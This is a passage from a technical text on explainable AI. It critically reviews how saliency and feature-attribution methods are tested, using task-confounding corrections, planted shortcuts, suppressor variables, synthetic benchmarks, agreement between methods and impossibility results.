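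They describe this as confounding, which in causal inference means that a common cause distorts a comparison. Here the common cause is the task, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests. To remove its influence, they average over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

where $E(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained one. The 2018 test corresponds to a sum that includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

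Yona and Greenfeld first added a task in which half the digits were missing their bottom half and the network had to tell halved digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the network trained on this task and an untrained one. If both tasks are equally likely, a whole digit comes from the new task with probability one third, since only half of that task's images are whole. The difference therefore has a weight of one third in the sum, and $\Lambda(x)$ isn't zero even if the ordinary digit task contributes nothing.

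In their next experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name what had been added. Both reached 99 per cent test accuracy. In the example maps, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other from a group that included baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group, which could appear in either position. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 until it reached about 77 per cent test accuracy. Its maps then highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from an untrained ResNet-18 and from the pretrained network before fine-tuning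 highlighted both photographs. The pretrained network is the more informative control because it already had useful filters but had not learned to ignore the baboon.

So guided backpropagation, which failed the original test, passed this one. The result rules out the claim that its maps never depend on what a network has learned. It doesn't contradict the finding by Sixt and colleagues that the maps don't depend on the last layer, because Yona and Greenfeld trained the digit and shape networks separately, so the lower layers differed as well. Fine-tuning may also have weakened ResNet-18's response to baboons in many layers. A harder test would be to train one network with a logit for each object and run the random-logit test.

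The evidence is also limited, because Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and showed example maps without similarity scores. Since both methods passed, they conclude that the sanity check may be too weak to choose between methods. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, infers from their work that a failed check does not prove a method is insensitive to weights in general, only that the architecture can produce plausible maps for some combinations of method and task. This is a fair reading, but a user whose task is one of those combinations still has good reason to avoid the method.

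### Planted shortcuts

Two-object tasks have a known answer because the experimenter decides which object determines the label. An experimenter can also create a known answer in ordinary photographs by adding a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it.

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then showed the trained network empty backgrounds, and it distinguished sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy. They needed this step to confirm that a correct map should highlight the background.

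The first mask gave all the credit to the background. The SSIM between the maps and this mask was 0.62 for the gradient, 0.69 for gradient-times-input, 0.65 for LRP with the epsilon rule and 0.58 for guided backpropagation, compared with nearly zero for random noise. The second mask was each method's own map of the empty background, with the animal's area blanked out. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an edge detector would find the same background edges with or without the animal and could also score well.

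In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps reveal wrong labels. They flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with its map from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the errors. But the network trained on the flipped labels still misclassified 6.8 per cent of its training images, so it may never have learned many of the wrong labels, and similar maps would be correct for those images.

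In the accompanying experiment, 54 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted labels were wrong.

### When the user doesn't know the shortcut

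In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the more difficult case in which the user does not already suspect a particular shortcut. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that the network then assigned to the shortcut's class. They classified a network as a shortcut network if this share was above 85 per cent, and as normal if it was below 10 per cent for every shortcut and class.

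The table gives the average SSIM for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. The ideal map gives credit only to the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and ideal map, tagged images | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map, tagged images | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
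| Shortcut and normal networks, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row has to be compared with the second to judge whether the methods detect the shortcut. In the first row alone, all four methods appear to find it, with guided backpropagation the best. But the normal network's maps resemble the ideal map almost as much, even though that network doesn't use the tag. On dog photographs, its gradient maps even scored higher than the shortcut network's, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A user who treated a bright tag in the map as evidence of the shortcut would often wrongly conclude that a normal network uses the tag.

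Adebayo and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the maps don't reveal the problem to users who have only untagged images. This is clearest for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly differed between the networks. The other three methods gave different maps, but these couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the image. To show whether 0.37 is unusually low, the study would also need the SSIM between maps from two normal networks with different random starts. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the shortcut was present.

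A second experiment with 200 participants compared people who knew about possible shortcuts with people who did not. TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output, was the only type of explanation that led participants to reject shortcut networks conclusively, and it did so only when they knew about possible shortcuts. The median recommendation with SmoothGrad maps was 3 in both groups.

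### Suppressor variables

A map should almost certainly highlight a planted shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the class and the network uses it. But a network can also use a feature that carries no information about the class by itself and improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case with two features. Suppose a pixel on an object has the value $x_1=z+\eta$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class and $\eta$ is the lighting. A pixel on the wall behind it records only the lighting, so $x_2=\eta$. If the lighting is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability in both classes, there are six equally likely images:

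| Class $z$ | Lighting $\eta$ | Object pixel $x_1$ | Wall pixel $x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A classifier that uses only the wall pixel can't do better than guessing. One that uses only the object pixel can get at most two thirds of the images right, because the values 1 and −1 each occur once in each class. The classifier $f=x_1-x_2$ is always right.

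For the third image, gradient-times-input gives $(3,-2)$, so the wall pixel receives substantial credit. This correctly describes the classifier. If we set the wall pixel of the last image to zero, the output changes from −1 to 1 and the prediction becomes wrong. Yet we can't infer anything about the class from the wall pixel's value alone. If the wall pixel recorded the lighting at half strength, the best classifier would be $x_1-2x_2$, and the gradient would be twice as large in magnitude for the wall as for the object.

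Wilming and colleagues treat any credit to the suppressor as an error, because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class. They argue that people usually assume such an association when software marks a feature as important. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all fail this standard, as does pixel flipping, a form of remove-and-classify. The methods that pass use statistics from the data as well as the model. One of these, the activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the object pixel scores 1 and the wall scores 0.

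Whether $(3,-2)$ or $(1,0)$ is the better map depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer needs the first, because the classifier will fail if a lamp behind the object means the wall and the object no longer have the same lighting. A doctor who wants to learn which parts of a scan indicate a disease needs the second, because the first could lead them to mistake a suppressor for a symptom.

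An earlier study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found in simulations that LRP, SHAP and several other methods assigned importance to suppressors. It acknowledged that the practical effect is hard to estimate and recommended simulations with realistic data from the user's own field.

### Synthetic images with known informative pixels

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this work to non-linear problems. For each problem, they generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with T and L shapes on a noisy background. In the simplest problem, each class has its own shape in a fixed place. In another, the shapes' position and rotation vary between images. In the XOR problem, every image contains both shapes. Each shape is either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

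The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape then has almost the same noise as one just inside it. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three types of model, all with average test accuracy above 80 per cent. One of their scores is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the informative pixels. In the XOR problem, the two shapes cover at least 512 of the 4,096 pixels, so a map of random values should score about an eighth or slightly more.

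They also scored four maps that don't use a model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. On smoothed backgrounds, one of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, beat nearly all the attribution methods on both the XOR problem and the one with moving shapes. The convolutional network had 100 per cent accuracy on both, so poor training can't explain the result. Different models with similar accuracy also produced very different maps.

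The edge detector succeeded partly because of the images. Clark and colleagues had to make the moving shapes very prominent before the models could learn the problem, and an edge filter easily finds a prominent shape on a smooth background. A high score on this problem is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects the network, and a map on a lone digit is weak evidence for the same reason.

Low scores on smoothed backgrounds are ambiguous too. In the simplest problem, logistic regression had 89.7 per cent accuracy with independent noise and 100 per cent with smoothed noise, although the shape had a smaller weight in the smoothed images. The model was probably using pixels around the shape to cancel the noise. If so, a faithful map should mark those pixels as important, but the benchmark would count them as false positives.

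The XOR problem also exposes a weakness in the definition of importance. Each shape is bright or dark equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Testing pixels one at a time for this association would reject every informative pixel along with the suppressors. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that determine the class by construction, but a user with real data doesn't know how the classes were determined.

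### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the XAI-TRIS images and brain scans with artificial lesions to evaluate a method that should give less credit to suppressors. The scans are a harder test because the lesions have irregular shapes and the surrounding anatomy varies. Every method's settings were tuned on validation images before the final comparison. If that tuning used the known answers, as seems likely, the results may be better than a user could achieve on real scans, which have no known answers to tune against.

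*Feature salience* (2026) also uses planted features, and tests whether attribution depends more on how visible a feature is or on how informative it is. The study trained networks on three versions of a two-class image task, in which translucent watermarks were absent, indicated the class, or appeared regardless of class. Attribution depended most on how strongly a structure stood out in the test image, and less on what the network had learned about it. The attribution methods also behaved much like edge detectors.

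Crediting an uninformative watermark is not necessarily an error, since a network may use the watermark to work out what lies underneath, as the classifier above used the wall. But when the study reversed the brightness scale, so that small numbers stood for bright pixels, the watermarks received substantially less credit. Gradient-times-input should behave this way, since its scores depend on how the pixel values are scaled. Reversing the scale neither adds nor removes information about the class, so a user can retrain a network on reversed images and check whether the same regions still stand out.

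## What agreement between methods shows

Two attribution methods can highlight the same features even on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers often cite such agreement to support a heatmap, but it is evidence of learning only if it is higher on the trained network than on an untrained one and the maps differ between the two networks.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement is the similarity of two methods' maps for the same network, input and logit. Cosine similarity and rank correlation can measure it, but many users of explanations look at simpler properties, such as which features score highest. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, 19 cared about the signs of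 those features, and 18 cared about their order. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six measures that use only ranks and signs. In the table, $d$ is the number of features and $k$ the number of top features, ranked by absolute score. The chance levels are for two maps that rank the features in random order, with positive and negative signs equally likely.

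| Measure | What it counts | Chance level | Chance level for $d=7$, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both maps include | $k/d$ | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | The same, if the signs also match | $k/2d$ | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both maps put in the same position | $1/d$ | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, if the signs also match | $1/2d$ | 0.07 |
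| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The formulas don't subtract these chance levels, so a reader has to. A feature agreement of 0.80 sounds high, but two sets of five features out of seven always share at least three. Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess gives

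$$\frac{0.80-0.71}{1-0.71}\approx0.30$$

Most photographs have their subject in the middle, so real maps don't rank features at random. Comparing one method's map of an image with the other method's map of a different image gives a more realistic chance level.

### Two studies of disagreement

In their main study, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. The last two fit a linear model to a network's responses to altered inputs. One of the datasets, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. The study used $k=5$, as in the last column of the table.

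The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each in the second. This pattern is expected from the formulas, because only the methods in the second pair multiply by the input. We therefore learn more from it about the methods than about the models.

For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, $k$ was 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90 per cent of the top features, which overstates the disagreement, because two methods could choose the same 11 words in a different order and score zero. With about 44 words, the chance level is also only 0.02. Feature agreement is easier to interpret, and was 0.61 between the gradient and gradient-times-input, compared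 with 0.25 by chance.

On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so these figures can't show which pair agrees more.

An earlier study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), examined the use of agreement to grade methods. In 2019 Jain and Wallace had argued that a language model's attention weights do not explain its predictions, partly because the weights correlated poorly with gradient-times-input and with the effect of leaving words out. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that their own methods were more faithful. *Order in the Court* tested this practice on 500 examples from each of five text datasets, comparing LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT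 and two SHAP methods on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a small transformer.

They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which equals $2p-1$ if $p$ is the pairwise rank agreement and there are no ties. They left out pairs of methods with similar algorithms, such as DeepLIFT and the SHAP method based on it. The average $\tau$ was 0.43 on the recurrent network and 0.11 on DistilBERT, so the methods put about 71 per cent of word pairs in the same order on the recurrent network and about 55 per cent on DistilBERT. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a $\tau$ of 0.87 for film-review sentences on the recurrent network but only 0.05 on DistilBERT. DeepLIFT handles multiplied activations badly, but this can explain at most part of the difference, because the recurrent network's gates multiply activations as well as DistilBERT's attention layers.

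Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging methods by whether they agree with each other. As Chaszczewicz also notes, the practice assumes that one of the methods is already close to ideal. There may instead be many equally faithful rankings, particularly of words that hardly matter. This objection is convincing for correlations over all the words in a text, because unimportant words make up most of the ranking, but it is less convincing for comparisons of the top few features.

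### Two methods on two networks

Both studies measured agreement only on trained networks, so they can't show how much of it came from training. To find out, an experimenter needs four maps of each image, one from each method on the trained network and one from each on an untrained network with the same architecture. Comparing the two methods' maps on the same network measures their agreement, with or without training. Comparing one method's maps across the two networks is an ordinary randomised-weights test.

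The null level is the agreement between the two methods on the untrained network. It includes all the agreement that the image, the architecture and the two formulas produce without learning. The experimenter should average over several random networks and explain the same logit throughout, as in any randomised-weights test. The biases should also be random, because if they were zero, methods that coincide only in that case would have a null level of 1.

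The two-feature network shows why all four maps are necessary. At the input $(2,1)$, the z+ map is $(4,1)$ and the gradient-times-input map is $(6,-1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Replacing the output weights 2 and 1 with the random draws −2 and 5 changes the z+ map to about $(8.7,4.3)$ and the gradient-times-input map to $(6,7)$, but their cosine similarity is still 0.92. The agreement on the original network is therefore no evidence that the maps reflect its output weights. The z+ map hardly changed: the cosine similarity between its original and randomized versions is 0.98, compared with 0.52 for gradient-times-input.

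Occlusion that sets one feature at a time to zero gives $(4,-1)$ on the original network and $(8,7)$ on the new one. Its cosine similarity with gradient-times-input is 0.997 before the change and 0.990 after it. The agreement again doesn't depend on the original weights, but here both maps changed a great deal, and both are right about the direction of each feature's effect. Agreement at the null level adds nothing to the evidence from each map alone, but this example shows that it doesn't prove the maps ignore the weights.

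| Agreement, trained | Agreement, untrained | Maps that change | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Neither | Both methods mostly reproduce the image or the effect of the architecture |
| High | High | One | The measure is too lenient, or both maps have little room to differ |
| High | High | Both | The methods are nearly equivalent on this architecture and count as one |
| High | Low | One | Training moved one map towards a picture that the other method always gives |
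| High | Low | Both | Training produced the agreement, possibly through what the network learned |
| Low | High | One or both | The methods coincide only under special conditions, such as zero biases |
| Low | Low | Any | Agreement supports neither map, and noise may be hiding a resemblance |

The fourth row shows why high agreement on the trained network and low agreement on the untrained one aren't enough. If a trained classifier relies on outlines, its gradient-times-input map may resemble an edge detector's output much more than an untrained network's map does, even though the edge detector provides no information about the classifier.

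Even when both maps change, training may have raised the agreement only by making them less noisy. Let $r_A$ be the correlation between method A's maps for two copies of an image with slight, independent noise, and $r_B$ the same for method B. If the noise in the two methods' maps is independent, the highest correlation they can be expected to reach is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

If training raises both $r_A$ and $r_B$ from 0.25 to 0.81, the agreement can rise from 0.25 to 0.81 even if the two methods' heatmaps would be identical without noise, both before and after training. The experimenter should therefore divide each agreement score by its own maximum before comparing the two networks. A third network, trained on shuffled labels, helps separate general-purpose filters from what the original network learned about its classes.

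*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something developers can control when they train a network. Training the network so that the methods agree may help someone who needs consistent explanations, but their agreement is then no longer independent evidence that either method is right.

### Other reasons why maps match

Comparison with an untrained network won't detect every uninformative kind of agreement, so the experimenter should first consider why the methods are likely to agree. The simplest reason is that they are mathematically equivalent, as LRP-0 and gradient-times-input are in ReLU networks. The experimenter can check for this by computing both maps on a few random networks with random biases. If the methods are equivalent, the maps will match to within rounding error.

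Different formulas may still share a factor. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference. Ancona and colleagues showed that one-feature occlusion does too:

$$S_c(x)-S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{[x_i=\alpha x_i]}\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_{[x_i=v]}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to $v$. Occlusion therefore multiplies each pixel by an average derivative, so its maps also contain some of the image's structure. Dividing both maps by the input, with zero-valued pixels left out, removes this shared factor and leaves a comparison between two kinds of derivative.

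Two methods that use the same reference input will both miss evidence in the parts of an image that match it. With a black reference, for example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both assign zero attribution to a black patch, even if the network treats darkness as a sign of disease. If the maps still agree after the experimenter changes the reference for both methods, the agreement doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

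Low-resolution maps are more likely to agree by chance. A Grad-CAM map on a 7-by-7 grid has only 49 values, even after software enlarges it to the size of the image. The rank correlation between two random rankings of $n$ values has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.14 for 49 values but only 0.004 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph. A correlation of 0.3 between two 7-by-7 maps of a single image would therefore be unremarkable. Smooth maps have the same problem at any resolution, because their neighbouring pixels aren't independent observations.

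Finally, two methods can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a network's output is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ and both features equal 1. The output is 1 and has levelled off, so the gradient is zero and gradient-times-input gives $(0,0)$. Occlusion also gives $(0,0)$, since either feature alone keeps the output at 1, but removing both takes the output to 0. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives $(0.5,0.5)$. In a majority vote among the three methods, neither feature would count as important.

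### When unlike methods agree

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they have less in common. LRP uses the network's weights and activations for a single unaltered image. Occlusion doesn't need the weights, and measures how the network's output changes when part of the image is covered. Noise in the backward pass can distort LRP and the odd appearance of a partly covered photograph can distort occlusion, but the methods don't share these sources of error.

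An experimenter can compare LRP and occlusion fairly by adding up the LRP scores within each patch that occlusion covers. Filling the patches with a blur or an average colour instead of black weakens the link through pixel values. The LRP rule should respond to the class, which rules out z+.

Agreement between LRP and occlusion is a test of LRP. Occlusion already measures how the output responds to missing patches, so a matching LRP map doesn't make that measurement more certain. But the match does give some reason to trust LRP on similar images where occlusion would take too long, unless the network behaves almost linearly, in which case the two methods would be expected to agree.

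### When methods disagree

Two methods can disagree without either having failed. Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion and integrated gradients on a handwritten zero, using a network with sigmoid activations. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. To find out which map was right, they set pixels to zero in the order each map ranked them. The output changed faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with integrated gradients' ranking.

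A study of five attribution methods concluded that occlusion better describes each pixel on its own, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of many. It also proved that none of the five can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per feature isn't enough to describe how features interact.

When two maps disagree, a user can often decide between them by changing an input whose effect they predict differently. For example, setting $x_2$ to zero in the two-feature network decides between z+ and gradient-times-input. No such change will settle a disagreement about a suppressor variable, because the two maps measure different things.

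Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners seldom have a principled way to choose when explanations disagree. In a separate online study, they showed participants pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

### A delivery planner with three explanations

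*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, July 2026) compared methods that disagreed about which kind of information mattered but did equally well on a test of faithfulness. The study examined neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi trained three encoders, which represent the customers and their constraints. One used attention and the other two were graph networks. He paired each encoder with two decoders, which choose the next stop. The first could select only stops that satisfied all the constraints, while the second had to learn the constraints from penalties.

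Afifi then grouped the input features into families and added up the absolute attribution in each. For the attention encoder, the gradient gave about 60 per cent to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40 per cent, to time windows. DeepLIFT gave more to the current state of the route. To measure faithfulness, he altered the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the planner chose a different stop. The planner did so in roughly half the cases, and the three methods' averages were within 0.02 of each other.

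Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can differ. That is possible, but his test can't establish it, because it alters whole customers and the attributions differ in how they weight families of features. Two methods could identify the same customer but divide the credit differently between the customer's demand and time window. Altering one family at a time would show which division was more accurate. The shares also needn't match even if both are correct, because the gradient depends on the units of each feature, whereas integrated gradients multiplies by the feature's change from the reference.

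Changing the attribution method mattered more here than retraining the network. For the attention encoder, the gradient gave the same dominant family in 95 to 99 per cent of comparisons between networks trained from different random starts.

All three methods did assign more credit to the current state of the route for the decoder trained with penalties. Agreement about a difference between networks is better evidence than agreement about a single map, since a bias that affects both networks equally cancels out. But this decoder also received extra inputs about that state, and an untrained version might show the same shift. Computing the family shares for untrained planners with both decoders would show whether it does.

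Afifi did include randomised weights in another test, in which he altered the customer that the gradient method ranked highest. The table shows the share of decisions that changed and the average fall in the log-probability of the original choice.

| Encoder | Decisions changed, trained | Decisions changed, random | Fall in log-probability, trained | Fall in log-probability, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
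| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 0.49 | 0.12 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with specialised sub-networks | 0.47 | 0.14 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

The trained attention network changed its decision only 1.7 times as often as the random one, compared with 4.2 and 3.5 times for the graph networks. Afifi infers that part of the attention encoder's saliency comes from its architecture and not from learning. Without the random networks for comparison, the three encoders would have looked almost the same.

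Another possible explanation is that the random attention network gave several stops nearly equal probabilities, so that any small disturbance would have changed its choice. Altering the top customer changed the choice 27 per cent of the time, yet barely affected the log-probability of the original choice. Altering a randomly chosen customer for each network would show how often an arbitrary disturbance changes the choice.

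### What complete and linear methods cannot establish

Agreement between integrated gradients and SHAP may be less reassuring than it seems, even though both methods satisfy formal axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these axioms, completeness and linearity, don't guarantee what many users expect. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a reference input, or its average output if there are several reference inputs. Linearity requires that when the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

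Suppose, for example, that a network $f$ has one input feature, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever values $f$ takes between 0 and 1.

- For $f(x)=|x-0.5|-0.5$ the score is 0, although the output rises as $x$ increases from 1.
- For $f(x)=0.5-|x-0.5|$ the score is also 0, although the output falls as $x$ increases from 1.
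- For $f(x)=\min(2x,1)$ the score is 1, although small changes around $x=1$ have no effect.

A feature can therefore score zero even though the output depends on it, and raising a feature with a positive score may not raise the output.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, some reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

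Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score $\phi$, there is a model that has this behaviour and to which every complete and linear method gives the score $\phi$. The methods can agree perfectly, in other words, and their common score still fails to determine what happens when the feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution to choose between two local behaviours:

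$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. No such test can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for both.

The theorem doesn't cover every method or question. The plain gradient isn't complete, and it reliably shows whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change. For a linear model, all the methods recover the model's behaviour. Integrated gradients also still divides up the total change from the reference, as intended. The failure comes from using that division to predict the effect of a smaller change.

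The guarantee also concerns worst-case models, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. They used each method's attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

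The image results are weaker evidence against integrated gradients and SHAP than the tabular results. The test changed the value of single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range, and even the gradient failed, although it must succeed for small enough changes. One pixel may have too little effect for this test to detect, so a heatmap could fail the test and still identify a region that matters.

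Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question by changing the input many times and recording the output. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output can't change too steeply. About 20,000 evaluations would have over a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of more than 1 per cent from a 5 per cent change in the pixels, and would never give a false positive. This method can check a particular claim that two heatmaps agree on, but it won't replace heatmaps for exploring an unfamiliar model, because the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

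### Judging explanations by their predictions

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) proposes comparing each explanation with the model instead of with another explanation. Selbæk and Hammer reason that a good description of how a model uses its features should make it possible to reconstruct the model's predictions. For each feature, they draw a curve that gives its effect at every value. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read off one effect from each curve and add them up, then compare the total with the actual output. Apart from a constant that sets the overall level, they fit nothing to the model's predictions at this stage, so the predictor can't learn what the explanation left out.

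Selbæk and Hammer applied this to tabular data with four methods. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction when one feature takes a given value. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the prediction to avoid unrealistic combinations of features. SHAP and LIME give scores for single cases, so they averaged the scores of cases with similar feature values to get curves.

The null explanations serve the same purpose as an untrained network, but they are made by damaging the explanation rather than the model. One of them shuffles the heights along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. The table gives the average $R^2$ on new cases, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

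| Method | Intact explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The large drop shows that the score depends on the content of the explanation. As a second control, Selbæk and Hammer made curves directly from the model's predictions, without any explanation method, and allowed each curve to be rescaled. These curves reached an average $R^2$ of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP under the same conditions. SHAP's lead is consistent across types of model, but most of its score can be reached without an explanation method.

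They also describe a version of the idea that fails because SHAP is complete. It predicts a new case by adding up the SHAP scores of each nearby case and averaging the totals. Completeness fixes each total at the model's output for that case minus a constant, so the individual scores don't affect the prediction, and invented scores with the same totals would work just as well. Likewise, the fact that a heatmap's scores add up to the logit is not evidence that the heatmap is correct.

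Selbæk and Hammer then used shuffled explanations to test other measures of quality. A measure should rate the intact explanation higher than the shuffled one, and random ratings would do so half the time. Faithfulness correlation, which compares attribution scores with the effects of removing groups of features, rated the intact explanation higher in 99.8 per cent of cases, the new measure in 99.5 per cent, and infidelity in only 35 per cent. Measures that reward simple or concentrated explanations did so less than 30 per cent of the time, although they were never meant to measure faithfulness. Two methods could therefore have similar scores on such a measure and both be wrong.

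The proposal doesn't transfer easily to heatmaps. A column in a table means the same thing in every row, but a pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a wing in another, so a curve of its effect would mean little. Adding up separate curves also leaves out interactions, which image classifiers depend on heavily. The shuffled null is easier to adapt. A tester can move a heatmap's scores to random positions, or use the heatmap of a different image, and check that the original does better on the chosen faithfulness test.

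## Sanity checks on transformers and language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its heatmap colours them instead of pixels. Most current language models are transformers. Their attention layers multiply activations together, and LRP needs new rules to pass relevance through these products. With these rules, LRP no longer gives the same map as gradient-times-input.

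### One score per token

Software can't differentiate a logit with respect to a word, so gradient-times-input adds up its products over each token's embedding:

$$A_t=\sum_i x_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{t,i}}$$

Here $x_{t,i}$ is the $i$th number in the embedding of token $t$, and $S$ is usually the logit of the next word. A tester who wants absolute scores has to decide whether to take absolute values before or after adding the products for each token. Suppose the products are 5 and −4 for one token and 1 and 1 for another. Adding first gives scores of 1 and 2, but taking absolute values first gives 9 and 2, which reverses the order.

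Multiplying the gradient by the input is less misleading in text than in images, because a row of words has no outline to recognise. If the gradient were pure noise, the input's only effect would be that tokens with longer embedding vectors tend to get larger absolute scores. Readers can still be misled, since almost any highlighted noun looks like a plausible reason for the model's output. In short sentences, unrelated heatmaps can also rank the tokens similarly by chance. For 11 tokens, the rank correlation between two random orders has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

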